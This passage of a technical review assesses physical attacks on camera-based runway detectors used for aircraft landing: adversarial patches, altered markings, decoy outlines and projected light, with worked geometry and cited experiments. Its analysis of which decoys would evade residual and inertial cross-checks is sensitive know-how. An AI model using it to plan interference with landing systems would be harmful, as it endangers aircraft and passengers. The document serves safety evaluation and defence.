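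A useful proof must also cover the corners together. If each corner is guaranteed only to move by at most one pixel, the near edge could still be two pixels too wide or too narrow, which changes the estimated range by roughly 190 m at 3,000 m in the worked example. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) divides the pose error a system can tolerate into a separate allowance for each keypoint. It names runway detection as an application and notes that separate allowances make the method overly conservative.

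Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, instead set one limit on the combined movement of all the keypoints. Their software searches for a possible network output that breaks the limit, and if none exists, the network is robust to the changes under test. Their example is a parked airliner, but the idea suits runways well because a joint limit could permit a harmless sideways shift of all four corners while restricting changes in width. They describe formal verification of keypoint detectors as "largely unexplored".

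### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have perturbed the pixels of runway images within a stated limit, used the resulting corners to estimate the aircraft's position with perspective-n-point (PnP), and reported the along-track, lateral and vertical errors separately. Li and colleagues attacked pixels but averaged distance errors together with angle errors. Theau and Ducoffe reported errors in metres, without a pixel attack. Newer work on keypoints mostly concerns verification.

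The geometry shows that a shift of a few pixels in the detected corners can matter at 3,000 m, and attacks on driving networks show that small changes to an image can cause large output errors. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a white-box attack could move an undefended runway detector's corners by that much. It is much less certain that the moved corners would agree on a single false pose and pass the residual test. An attack that scattered them at random would often make the aircraft lose its camera-based position estimate without steering it off course.

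## Printed and painted adversarial patches on the ground

An attacker needs access only to the ground to place an adversarial patch, whereas a digital attack requires access to the aircraft. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) explain that researchers turned to patches because earlier attacks were often physically infeasible or needed training data that is hard to obtain.

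Nobody appears to have published a test of a patch, printed or simulated, on a runway detector. Li and colleagues list robustness to adversarial attacks among three main challenges for runway detection, but their attacks were digital. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) simulated 23 physical attacks against 48 detectors, but all the targets were vehicles, people or traffic signs. The closest physical evidence comes from cars photographed from above, a much easier view for an attacker than a runway on approach.

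### A small area changed without limit

The digital attacks described so far changed each pixel only slightly. A patch changes only the pixels it covers, but can give them any colour. In the earlier toy detector, changing all 10,000 pixels by one brightness step lowered the score by 0.39. If the pixels start at medium brightness, an attacker can get the same drop by turning about 80 of them, less than 1 per cent of the image, fully black or white. The drawback is that people can see the change.

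A patch can also affect predictions outside the area it covers, because a network combines information from different parts of the image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patches that hide an object from a detector without touching it. It reports drops in average precision of up to 88 per cent with white-box access and 85 per cent with black-box access.

A patch can hide an object through its pattern as well as by covering part of it. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), relatively small patches hid whole parked aircraft from detectors, while random noise patches of similar size had much less effect. The researchers inserted the patches digitally and left real-world tests to future work.

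### Optimising over many views

A pattern designed for one image often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the pattern over many simulated views at once. In simplified form, each simulated image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · C(T(p)),

where x is the original image and p the pattern. T warps the pattern into the right perspective for a particular camera position, C imitates printing and lighting, and m is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The search then looks for the pattern that gives the largest average loss over randomly drawn images, positions and lighting:

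maximise over p: E[J(θ, x′, y)].

A pattern with a moderate effect in every view can therefore beat one that works perfectly in a single view and fails in the rest.

A patch designed to work across many vehicles and heights is less effective than one fitted to a single image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attacked a network that labels each pixel of a simulated overhead image as vehicle or background. When they fitted a patch to one image, the network lost 47 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. When they used a single patch for all vehicles and heights, it lost only 6.5 per cent. Limiting the patches to printable designs reduced these losses to 26 and 3 per cent respectively.

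An attacker at an airport would have an easier task in that the pattern would have to work on only one runway and from a narrow approach cone. But it would also have to keep working as the aircraft flew from 3 km away to 500 m and the pattern's apparent size grew sixfold.

Simulating more conditions during training doesn't clearly make patches more effective. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added weather such as rain, fog and snow to the simulated views for some of their patches. They concluded that this was unnecessary because those patches lowered the detector's confidence less. But the same patches reduced mAP further in all six comparisons, for example to 4.1 per cent instead of 6.0 for a patch on a car roof.

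### Ten metres seen at 3 degrees

Suppose a flat square, 10 m on each side, lies at the aiming point of a runway, and an aircraft with the 2,448-pixel camera used earlier approaches it on a 3-degree path. From D metres away, the square appears 2,120 × 10/D pixels wide. Its height in the image is its width times sin 3°, or about one nineteenth of the width.

| Distance to the square | Time left at 70 m/s | Flat, full image | Flat, image reduced to 640 pixels | Upright, full image |
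|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 43 s | 7 × 0.4 pixels | 1.8 × 0.1 | 7 × 7 |
| 1,165 m (decision height) | 17 s | 18 × 1 | 5 × 0.2 | 18 × 18 |
| 500 m | 7 s | 42 × 2 | 11 × 0.6 | 42 × 42 |
| 280 m | 4 s | 76 × 4 | 20 × 1 | 76 × 76 |

Until the aircraft reaches decision height, the whole square is less than one pixel high. From 500 m, each pixel covers about 24 cm across the runway but 4.5 m along it, so the camera can't record lengthwise details shorter than a few metres, however sharp the print.

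In overhead imagery, a much smaller patch can cover far more pixels. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a 2 m decal at a resolution that made it about 36 by 36 pixels, or roughly 1,300 in all. The 10 m square has 25 times the area but covers only about 94 pixels from 500 m.

A sharper camera measures the runway's corners more precisely, but it also helps an attacker by recording more of any pattern on the ground. With the 4,000-pixel, 30-degree camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated, the square would be about 3 pixels high at decision height and 8 at 500 m.

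### What happens to fine patterns

A camera pixel records the average light from the area it covers, so neighbouring light and dark shapes blend into grey. From 3 km, the square fills at most 37 per cent of the height of a pixel row, so even a plain white square on black ground would show at most 37 per cent of its full contrast if it fell within a single row. Reducing the image to 640 pixels averages the pattern again. Cropping the original image instead avoids this second loss but can't recover details that the camera never recorded.

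Haze also reduces contrast with distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent. When visibility is 10 km, a pattern keeps about 41 per cent of its contrast at 3 km and 86 per cent at 500 m. When visibility is 3 km, it keeps 5 per cent at 3 km and 61 per cent at 500 m.

Motion blur depends mainly on how fast the camera turns. If turbulence pitches the nose at 5 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image smears vertically by nearly 2 pixels, which is almost the full height of the square seen from 500 m.

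These effects are much less damaging to upright surfaces, which keep their full height in the image. Results for stop signs or the backs of vehicles are therefore weak evidence about patterns on the ground. Upright surfaces are also scarce near a runway because airports keep tall objects away from it. Any upright surface placed there to deceive a detector would also be a physical obstacle.

An attack does not necessarily need fine detail. Woo and Lee varied how strongly their optimisation favoured smooth patterns and measured how much the resulting patches reduced the detector's confidence in digital tests. Patches with no smoothing reduced it by 33 per cent, moderately smooth ones by about 80 per cent and the smoothest by 47 per cent. But even the smooth patterns varied both horizontally and vertically, and a pattern only 2 pixels high has little room to vary vertically.

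### Printable colours

Screens can show colours that printers can't reproduce. Many patch designers therefore penalise unprintable colours, usually with a generic list. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and found that the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than the requested ones.

The researchers then optimised two sets of patches with identical settings, one using idealised colours and the other using only colours the printer had reproduced. The printable patches were not consistently weaker. Across three repeats, they were more effective against three of six standard pixel-labelling networks, and less effective against a network that takes text prompts and at least two of four object detectors. The vividness and number of colours did not explain the differences, since three random palettes matched on both had success rates from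 3.5 to 13.6 per cent. The researchers did not determine the cause.

A printer's limited colours are not a dependable defence. Stricter limits had a much greater effect. When the researchers also removed fine detail, discouraged abrupt colour changes and kept the pattern close to an ordinary design, the success rate of a 1.2 m patch against one network fell from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent.

None of these measurements covers paint on a runway. Tyre rubber and wear change the paint's colour, and at a grazing angle a smooth or wet surface reflects much of the sky, which washes out the colours underneath.

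### Printed patches on cars

Three studies of overhead imagery tested printed patches against networks that detect vehicles. One is by Woo and Lee, and another is by Shrestha and colleagues. The third, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reports a series of desert tests by researchers mostly at RAND, an American research institute.

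| Study | Printed patch | Camera height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | 1.2 × 0.8 m on car roofs, or strips around the car | 40 to 60 m | Average confidence fell by 25 to 80 per cent |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Scaled-down decals on toy vehicles | Equivalent to 21 to 49 m | No success in 21 pairs of photographs |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Up to 1.2 × 1.2 m, on a Jeep or on the ground | Mostly 122 m | No frame in which a patch worked |

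Woo and Lee's results are the most favourable to an attacker. They had white-box access to a YOLOv3 car detector and used 7,351 frames filmed from a tall building and a drone. In digital tests, patches around the car reduced the detector's confidence the most, by 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for roof patches. When printed, the roof patches worked better. On the side street filmed from the building, they reduced average confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, compared with 25 to 57 per cent for patches around the car.

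Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and alignment weakened the surrounding patches, while a roof patch moves with the car. There is little reason to expect the same weakness on a runway, because a runway doesn't move and paint on it stays aligned.

The printed figures warrant caution for two reasons. They may not be new measurements, because the caption of their table cites an earlier experiment, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). The printed results also include no random pattern for comparison. In the digital tests, a random roof patch alone cut mAP from 56 to 20 per cent, so part of the printed effect may come from covering the roof.

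*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that printed patches can work, using a setup modelled on the same earlier experiment. A roof patch lowered an undefended detector's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01. The confidence of another detector, trained further on images of the street, fell from 0.96 to 0.38, below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. The patches also worked despite motion blur in a test with palm-sized cars, where the undefended detector's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.11.

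The same researchers found a defence that takes fairly little effort. They blacked out the background in some training images and pasted random patterns onto the cars, which kept average confidence at 0.75 against the printed patch on the street. A developer could try the random patterns on runway images, although blacking out the background might remove useful context.

These tests show that an adversarial pattern can still work when printed in real ink and viewed in sunlight from tens of metres away. On a runway approach, the distances are roughly ten to fifty times greater and the view is nearly horizontal. A patch that covers much of a car roof covers a large part of the target object, but the 10 m square at the threshold would cover about 1 per cent of the runway's image from 500 m.

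### The desert tests

Hartnett and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep in the Mojave Desert, in bright sun and dust, with trees partly hiding it. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, across 22 videos and four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector.

The patches were effective when the researchers inserted them digitally. One version of the detector, trained on drone footage, had an mAP of 0.71 both on clean images and on images with a random pattern. An optimised patch reduced it to 0.14, and a larger one to 0.02. But the detector's recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patches therefore mostly added false detections, which would matter during a landing approach only if one ranked above the real runway.

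The printed patches again triggered many false detections when photographed close up with a phone, so poor printing was probably not the main cause of the failure. Hartnett and colleagues suspect scale, because in one example shrinking either a digital patch or its background to 89.5 per cent of its size removed the effect. For an aircraft 500 m from a patch, the same change in scale corresponds to less than a second of flight.

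However, their test put the attack at a disadvantage. They optimised all but one of the patches without simulating different views, and varying the scale for the remaining patch brought no noticeable improvement. The printed patches were also far smaller than the size they were optimised for. One covered an area 48 m wide in the satellite images used to design it, but was printed only 1.2 m wide. If the drone's camera had an 84-degree field of view, as in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a patch designed to span 160 pixels would have spanned about 11 pixels from 122 m.

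The failure is therefore weak evidence that a well-matched patch would fail against a drone. A patch on a runway would also be subject to outdoor light, dust and changing distance, and would also appear small in the image. But a runway attacker could prepare for that size in advance, and a runway detector, unlike the detectors in the desert, would have trained on the view it uses in service.

### The effect of viewing angle

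Shrestha and colleagues provide the most useful data on viewing angle, although their tests stop well short of the 87 degrees from vertical at which a camera on a 3-degree runway approach views the ground. In their simulation, the printable patch succeeded against one pixel-labelling network in 28.9 per cent of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical. The rate fell to 4.0 per cent at 40 to 50 degrees, and the patch failed in all 80 cases at 60 to 70 degrees.

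This decline occurred partly because the researchers optimised the patch only for views within 8 degrees of vertical. A patch designed for shallow views would probably do better at them, but it would still cover very little of the image. A flat square keeps 42 per cent of its apparent height when viewed at 65 degrees from vertical and only 5 per cent at 87.

Distance had a similarly large effect. In near-vertical views, the success rate was 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 m and 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 m.

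For each attack, Shrestha and colleagues also tested an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four object detectors, the optimised patches succeeded in 2.9 to 6.8 per cent of cases, but the ordinary decal accounted for half to nine tenths of that. Any patch test on a runway would need the same comparison, because a large unfamiliar object might disturb a detector even without an optimised pattern.

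Their physical test used toy vehicles, mostly because scaling down the object and the distance together leaves the image geometry unchanged. No patch succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated height range, but with so few pairs the true success rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the test could not show whether printing weakened the attack. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) also tested patches on model cars, and found that one coloured to match grass lowered mAP to 27.4, compared with 30.8 for an earlier design. A patch can therefore blend in with its surroundings and still be effective.

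### Could a patch work near the threshold?

The argument that ground patches are a threat depends on the last few hundred metres of the approach. The aircraft crosses the threshold at a height of about 16 m, so the camera views a pattern there from a steeper angle than one at the aiming point. From 500 m before the threshold, a 10 m square at the threshold is almost 4 pixels high in the image, and from 200 m it is about 13.

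There is some evidence that fixed patches can mislead networks that estimate position as well as those that detect objects. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) summarises an experiment by Nemcovsky and colleagues on visual odometry, which uses a camera's images to estimate how far it has travelled. The fixed patches caused large errors in the estimated distance over sequences of images and from different angles, in simulation and in the real world.

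The argument against such a patch is that it becomes visible when pixel errors have the least effect on the estimated position. At 500 m before the threshold, the runway's near edge is about 190 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error in the runway's slant shifts the estimated lateral position by less than 30 cm. Shifting the estimate by 10 m would take an error of about 36 pixels, nearly a fifth of the runway's width. At 3 km, a 4-pixel error would produce the same 10 m shift, but the square patch is less than half a pixel high at that distance.

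If a patch works only from 500 m, the aircraft is already about 7 seconds from the threshold when the patch takes effect, so false guidance has little time to build up. Hiding the runway from the detector at that point might be easier than moving its detected corners by 36 pixels, but the aircraft would then lose its camera-based position estimate instead of following a false one.

A bigger pattern would be visible earlier, but to look as tall as it is wide, a pattern 10 m across would have to run about 190 m along the runway. Pilots and airport inspectors would almost certainly notice it, and it would be closer to a repainted runway than to a patch. Hartnett and colleagues also argue that an attack with an optimised pattern matters only if it works at least as well as simpler deception. On a runway, simpler deception includes covering or changing the existing markings, which are already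 large enough for a detector to use from a distance.

For the camera in this example, a ground patch of about 10 m is very unlikely to steer an aircraft off course before decision height. A failure late in the approach is plausible but untested. Researchers could test for it in simulation by rendering optimised and ordinary patterns of the same size over complete approaches and comparing the position errors in metres.

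## Altered runway markings and decoy outlines

An attacker could change the lines and edges that a runway detector has learned to recognise. An altered marking is a real runway marking that someone has removed, moved or added, while a decoy outline imitates all or part of a runway. Adversarial patches, by contrast, are patterns optimised to exploit the network's weaknesses, and may look meaningless to a person.

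An attacker using altered markings or decoys doesn't need to know the network's gradients, because any network trained to find runways should respond to lines and edges. The changes may also mislead pilots, who rely on the same features. No published study appears to have tested a runway detector on approach to a runway with altered markings. The evidence comes from studies of road driving and taxiing, and from calculation.

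### Deception without optimisation

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, by Wang, He and colleagues, directly compares an optimised pattern with an ordinary picture in road driving. The researchers digitally placed flat 2 by 4 m posters on the road in stored driving images, 7 to 10 m from the car. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The researchers made 2,000 attempts against each of six detectors.

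| Poster | Success rate across the six detectors |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 to 1.5% |
| Random pattern | 1.4 to 8.0% |
| Photograph of a real vehicle | 6.3 to 45.1% |
| Pattern optimised to mislead the detector and resemble road surface | 37.3 to 62.6% |

The photograph was almost as effective as the optimised poster against one detector (45.1 per cent compared with 49.1) and far less effective against another (6.3 compared with 44.5). Both would probably have lower rates against a landing system, because the study counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, while runway studies have used cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.5.

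A runway may be easier to imitate than a car because it is a flat surface with paint on it. A painted copy of the right size would have the correct perspective from every point on the approach, whereas a photograph of a car laid flat on a road has the wrong shape because a real car stands upright.

An altered marking can also be an optimised pattern. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate the cracks, dirt and peeling paint on old road signs, then searched for damage that looked like ordinary wear but was most likely to make a sign classifier fail. Adding these images to the training data made classifiers better at reading signs with real damage, which suggests that similar training might help runway detectors handle worn paint.

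### What runway markings show

Marking standards are written for pilots, but they also show which lines could affect a camera's position estimate. *Runway Markings*, part of the FAA's Aeronautical Information Manual (AIM), describes the centreline, aiming point and touchdown zone markings. AIM (2023) describes the side stripes, and *Regulatory Article 3514*, a British rule for military aerodromes, describes the threshold stripes.

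| Marking | What it shows a pilot | What a change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripes | Where the landing surface begins, and roughly how wide it is | Range |
| Side stripes | The runway's edges | Range, through apparent width |
| Centreline | The middle of the runway and its direction | Lateral offset |
| Aiming point | A point about 300 m past the threshold | Range, if the network uses it as a keypoint |
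| Touchdown zone bars | Distance along the runway, in steps of 150 m | Range, if the network uses them as keypoints |

Some markings closely resemble a runway edge. Under the British rule, threshold stripes start 6 m past the threshold and reach to within 3 m of each edge, so they span 39 m on a runway 45 m wide. If a detector mistook the outermost stripes for the edges, and PnP estimated distance from width alone, an aircraft 3,000 m away would appear to be about 3,460 m away.

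Paint can define a runway's official width. Where a runway has side stripes, EASA's aerodrome design standard, *CS-ADR-DSN Issue 4*, measures the width to the outside of the stripes. The pavement may extend beyond this painted edge.

Lines along the runway remain visible from much farther away than lines across it. In the earlier worked example, with the aircraft 3,000 m from the threshold, a line 1.8 m wide appears more than a pixel wide if it runs along the runway, but less than a tenth of a pixel high if it runs across. Changes to the side edges could therefore affect the estimate early in the approach, while changes to a threshold line would matter mostly near the end.

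Airports also move markings for legitimate reasons. A displaced threshold, which the FAA's *AC 150/5340-1M* (2019) covers, is painted some way past the start of the pavement. Moving one marking can make it conflict with another. Under an older edition, *AC 150/5340-1K Change 1* (2010), an operator who moves the aiming point more than 61 m to clear a runway intersection may also have to displace the threshold. A detector could check these relationships, because an attacker who changed one marking might leave it inconsistent with the others.

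Public training data doesn't prepare detectors for altered markings. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues kept only runways with threshold stripes and discarded images with missing or heavily degraded markings. They also located the runway corners for their labels by detecting these stripes in overhead views. These choices improved the labels, but a high score on LARD 2.0 is no evidence that a detector can handle a missing or misplaced threshold.

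### Inside a runway keypoint network

The best evidence on which features a runway network uses comes from Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and represents each as a list of numbers. Each image was 224 by 224 pixels and was divided into 256 squares. To predict each runway corner, the network gives every square a weight and takes the weighted average of the squares' centres. Half of the test images had an average corner error below about 1.9 pixels.

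The researchers then broke each square's numbers down into a few recurring components, called atoms, from a dictionary of 512. LARD 2.0 includes images of the same runways from several image generators, so they could compare how often each atom was active in images from four of them. They classed atoms that were about equally active in all four as content, and atoms concentrated in one or two as style. They split the classes at the median, so each contained half the atoms.

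Content atoms accounted for 81.7 per cent of the network's reliance score. This score combines how strongly an atom affects the corner predictions with how often and how strongly it is active. The squares that activated selected content atoms most strongly showed threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines.

The score doesn't prove that the network depends on those features. Valentin and colleagues did not test whether erasing a marking or switching off an atom moved the predicted corners, and they leave such tests to future work. Their definition of content also includes anything that all four image sources share, such as clear skies. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, had almost the same content share (79.8 per cent), but its median error was 3.2 pixels.

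A network that relies on runway structure should be less vulnerable to irrelevant textures, but a decoy outline could still fool it by reproducing that structure. The researchers also built a monitor that checks whether enough of the important atoms are active. Using about 34 atoms, it distinguished images containing the runway from images containing none of its corners with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor might reject a runway with missing markings, but a convincing decoy would probably pass.

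Because this kind of network uses a weighted average, a decoy could also bias it even when the real runway gets more weight. If the network gave 80 per cent of each corner's weight to the true runway and 20 per cent to an identical outline 60 m to the left, every predicted corner would shift 12 m towards the decoy, and the four corners would fit a single false pose. Nobody has tested whether the weights would divide the same way at every corner.

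### Choosing between parallel runways

Airports with parallel runways supplied about 64.3 per cent of the images that Valentin and colleagues used. Two or three runways could appear in one image, with nothing to show which was the aircraft's target. The researchers therefore marked the target runway with a block of 7 by 7 pixels in the image's top left corner, coloured red for left, blue for right and green for centre. They left the block out when the runway's name had no left, right or centre suffix.

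They describe the coloured block as a simple research solution and suggest that a flight-ready system could give the network this information separately. That would also be safer, because a digital attack that recoloured 49 pixels might switch the network to another runway.

A left or right label works only if the system knows which surfaces are runways. If a decoy lay to the left of two real runways, the label "left" could refer to the decoy. At an airport with a single runway, the network would receive no label.

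The aircraft's direction of flight doesn't solve the problem either. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways that the aircraft was lined up with, within set limits, but it still detected more than half of the runways just outside those limits. A second detector, trained on both groups, detected about 95 per cent of the runways just outside the limits.

A decoy outline near the real runway could fall within LARD 2.0's limit on lateral position, which allows the aircraft to be up to 3 degrees to either side of a runway's centreline, measured from the threshold. If the outline is parallel to the runway and 60 m away, an aircraft on the true centreline is within the limit for both surfaces until it is about 1,150 m from the threshold.

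### The geometry of a decoy

Suppose a detector selects an outline the same size as the true runway, parallel to it and 60 m to one side. The software pairs the outline's corners with the surveyed coordinates of the true runway, so PnP places the aircraft 60 m from its true position. From 3,000 m, the outline's near corners appear about 42 pixels from the true runway's and its far corners about 21, the same shifts that would appear if the aircraft were 60 m off the centreline.

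The residual test would not detect the error. Orientation data from the inertial sensors would not reveal it either, because the decoy points in the same direction as the runway. The error exceeds both ICAO's 40 m lateral alert limit and the width of a 45 m runway, and an aircraft that followed the estimate would fly to the decoy.

A half-sized outline would instead make PnP double both the range and the height. Seen from 3,000 m away and 173 m up, an outline 22.5 m wide and 1,500 m long looks exactly like a full-sized runway seen from 6,000 m away and 346 m up, so there would again be no mismatch between the corners.

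Doubling the estimated range, an error of 3,000 m, affects the descent path much less than its size suggests. If the outline starts level with the true threshold, the aircraft would still descend at 3 degrees, but towards a point about 152 m past the threshold instead of 305 m. Its path would be about 8 m too low throughout, leaving very little room under the wheels of a large aircraft at the threshold. The software would also estimate the aircraft's height at twice its true value, and if the flare depended on the camera's height estimate, it would begin far too late.

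Moving the threshold marking can mislead landing software without a complete decoy. Suppose an airport repaints the threshold 300 m closer to arriving aircraft, but the software keeps the old surveyed coordinates. If PnP calculates range from the width of the near edge, it will underestimate the aircraft's distance from the old threshold by 300 m. The aircraft would then aim about 5 m past the old threshold instead of 305 m past it. That aim point is short of EASA's touchdown zone, which begins at 60 m. At 3,000 m, with typical corner errors of 1 pixel, the result would pass the residual test whether or not the orientation was known.

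Other information on the aircraft could expose these errors:

| What the detector finds | Error in the estimate | Information that would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sized outline 60 m to one side | 60 m laterally | Satellite or ILS position; an airport map, if the detector also reports the true runway |
| Half-sized outline | Range and height doubled | Radio altimeter; speed from the inertial sensors; satellite position |
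| Threshold 300 m too close | About 300 m along the track | Satellite position; an up-to-date runway database |
| Same-sized outline turned by 3 degrees | 3 degrees of yaw, plus a position error | Heading from the inertial sensors |

The half-sized outline is the easiest to catch. The radio altimeter would read 173 m when the camera reported 346 m, a larger difference than most terrain near an airport could explain. The approach speed estimated from the camera would also be 140 metres per second, when the inertial sensors measured 70.

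The parallel outline is harder to catch because it leaves height, speed and heading correct. If satellite navigation had failed only recently, the inertial sensors could still help catch it. A typical airliner's inertial position drifts by roughly one nautical mile an hour, or about 60 m in two minutes. After several minutes, the drift could be as large as the error caused by the decoy. A sudden switch from the true runway to the decoy would be easier to notice because the estimated position would jump 60 m between two frames.

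The simplest defence may be to compare the number of runways detected with the number on the map. If the map shows one runway and the detector finds two, that is a reason to treat both detections as suspect. Software that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate would miss the mismatch.

### Tyre marks and misleading lines on the ground

The closest experiments to an altered-marking test concern taxiing, where the camera sees the markings from a few metres above the ground. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, uses a neural network to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), researchers from Boeing and two University of California campuses tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator.

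Researchers testing TaxiNet originally superimposed a tyre mark on the runway and varied its position and appearance, but dropped it from the study after experiments showed that its effect on the network was negligible. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures, so the evidence is weak, but it shows that an added mark doesn't necessarily disturb a network, even one that follows lines. Missing markings may matter more, since the aircraft veered off the runway at an intersection where the centreline and edge markings were obscured.

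A mark that resembles the centreline can be much more harmful. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) studied a version of TaxiNet on a simulated runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington state. From one starting position, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully.

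The researchers confirmed the cause with night images, in which the marking was too dark to see and the network did not make the mistake. When they blended in the daytime marking and gradually made it brighter, the error in the estimated lateral position grew. The failure also required a particular position and heading. Random testing needed an average of 145 simulations to find one example, so a developer could easily have missed the failure.

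This marking was part of the simulated runway, and nobody had designed it to deceive a network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an ordinary line in the wrong place can mislead a network that follows lines. It is weaker evidence about landing, because a detector on approach has the whole runway in view and can compare several markings and edges.

Taxiways could act as natural decoys. In *Runway vs. Taxiway*, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) describe both surfaces as road-like and identify line colour as the key difference, with white lines on runways and usually yellow ones on taxiways. Their first classifier, built from 500 aircraft camera images, kept confusing the two. More varied images improved it, but very similar textures still caused errors. Colour would help less from several kilometres away, where a narrow line fills only a small part of a pixel and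 blends with the surrounding pavement.

### Wrong-surface landings by human crews

Pilots also mistake one surface for another. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where other airliners were waiting, and climbed away shortly before reaching the ground. The crew expected to see two parallel runways and land on the right-hand one. The left runway was closed and unlit, so they mistook the open runway for the left one and the taxiway for the right.

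Nobody had altered any markings, and the incident is evidence about people, not neural networks. It also doesn't show how often crews make this mistake. But a network whose only rule is to choose the right-hand runway could make it for the same reason.

Decoys differ from optimised patches because they can mislead the crew as well as the network. If a patch confuses only the network, the pilot remains an independent check. If a false outline or misplaced threshold also looks right to the pilot, the pilot may accept the camera's error instead of correcting it, especially at night or in poor visibility. A crew that knows the airport is much more likely to notice the problem in clear daylight.

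### Scale, visibility and inspection

Altering markings takes no machine-learning expertise, and the new paint would affect every approach until someone removed it.

The main argument against a full decoy is its size. A runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long covers 13.5 hectares, and its outline alone is more than 6 km long. Even the half-sized version has an outline of about 3 km. Lines alone might not be enough, because the ground beside a runway is often grass, which doesn't look like pavement. Airport staff, air traffic controllers and the crews of other aircraft could also see the work or its result.

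Altering existing markings would take far less paint, but it would have to happen on a runway that staff inspect and aircraft use. Removing a few stripes might pass for wear for a while, but it would be more likely to lower the detector's confidence than to make it report a particular false position. The aircraft could then fall back on other instruments or climb away. Moving a threshold convincingly would mean changing several markings together, which would be hard to hide.

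A deliberate full-sized decoy therefore seems very unlikely at a staffed airport. Accidental versions are more realistic, such as a parallel taxiway, a closed runway with its old markings still visible, or a threshold that the airport has repainted before the database is updated. A detector that fails in these cases would be unsafe even without an attacker. Developers could test for such failures in the simulators that already produce LARD 2.0's images, by removing, moving or duplicating markings and measuring the change in estimated position.

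## Projected light and lasers aimed at the camera

An attacker can use light to change what a camera records. The light can be on for one aircraft and off before the next, so a later inspection of the runway would find nothing. But it has to be bright enough to register over the other light in the scene, which is a severe limit in daylight.

The attack experiments below used road signs, pedestrians and household objects, not runways. The only runway evidence comes from a simulation of natural lighting.

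### How light can interfere

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, separate attacks that change the scene from attacks that disturb the camera. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) divides light-based attacks similarly. For a landing system, it also matters whether light entering the camera adds a false pattern or blinds the sensor.

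| Mechanism | Effect on the image | Most likely wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Light projected on the ground | A picture or pattern appears on the surface | A missed runway, or the corners of a false outline |
| Light that adds a false pattern | Bands, spots or reflections appear that are not in the scene | A missed runway, a displaced box, or corners that fit no pose |
| Light that saturates the sensor | Pixels reach their maximum value and lose all detail | No runway, or a few badly placed corners |

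The last column is inferred from the geometry, not from test results. Projected light is the most likely of these to produce a false pose that fits all four corners, because an outline projected on the ground keeps the correct perspective throughout the approach, as a painted decoy would. A pattern that forms inside the camera doesn't grow as the aircraft gets closer, so an attacker would have to keep adjusting it.

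### Why daylight defeats a projector

One lumen spread over one square metre gives an illuminance of 1 lux. A projector that emits 10,000 lumens, several times the output of an office model, would therefore add 100 lux to an area of 100 square metres. Direct midday sun gives roughly 100,000 lux.

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) gives lower figures for other conditions: about 18,000 lux on a sunny day, 400 lux at a clear sunrise or sunset, and 40 lux at a cloudy one.

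| Light already on the ground | Illuminance | Increase from 100 lux of projected light |
|---|---|---|
| Direct midday sun | 100,000 lux | 0.1% |
| Sunny day, lower estimate | 18,000 lux | 0.6% |
| Sunrise or sunset, clear | 400 lux | 25% |
| Sunrise or sunset, overcast | 40 lux | 250% |

In full sun, the projector would change a mid-grey pixel by roughly a tenth of one brightness step, while some of the digital attacks described earlier changed pixels by up to 8 steps. An area of 100 square metres is also small on a runway. The same projector would add only about 5 lux if its light were spread over the 10 by 190 m pattern that would look square from the approach path.

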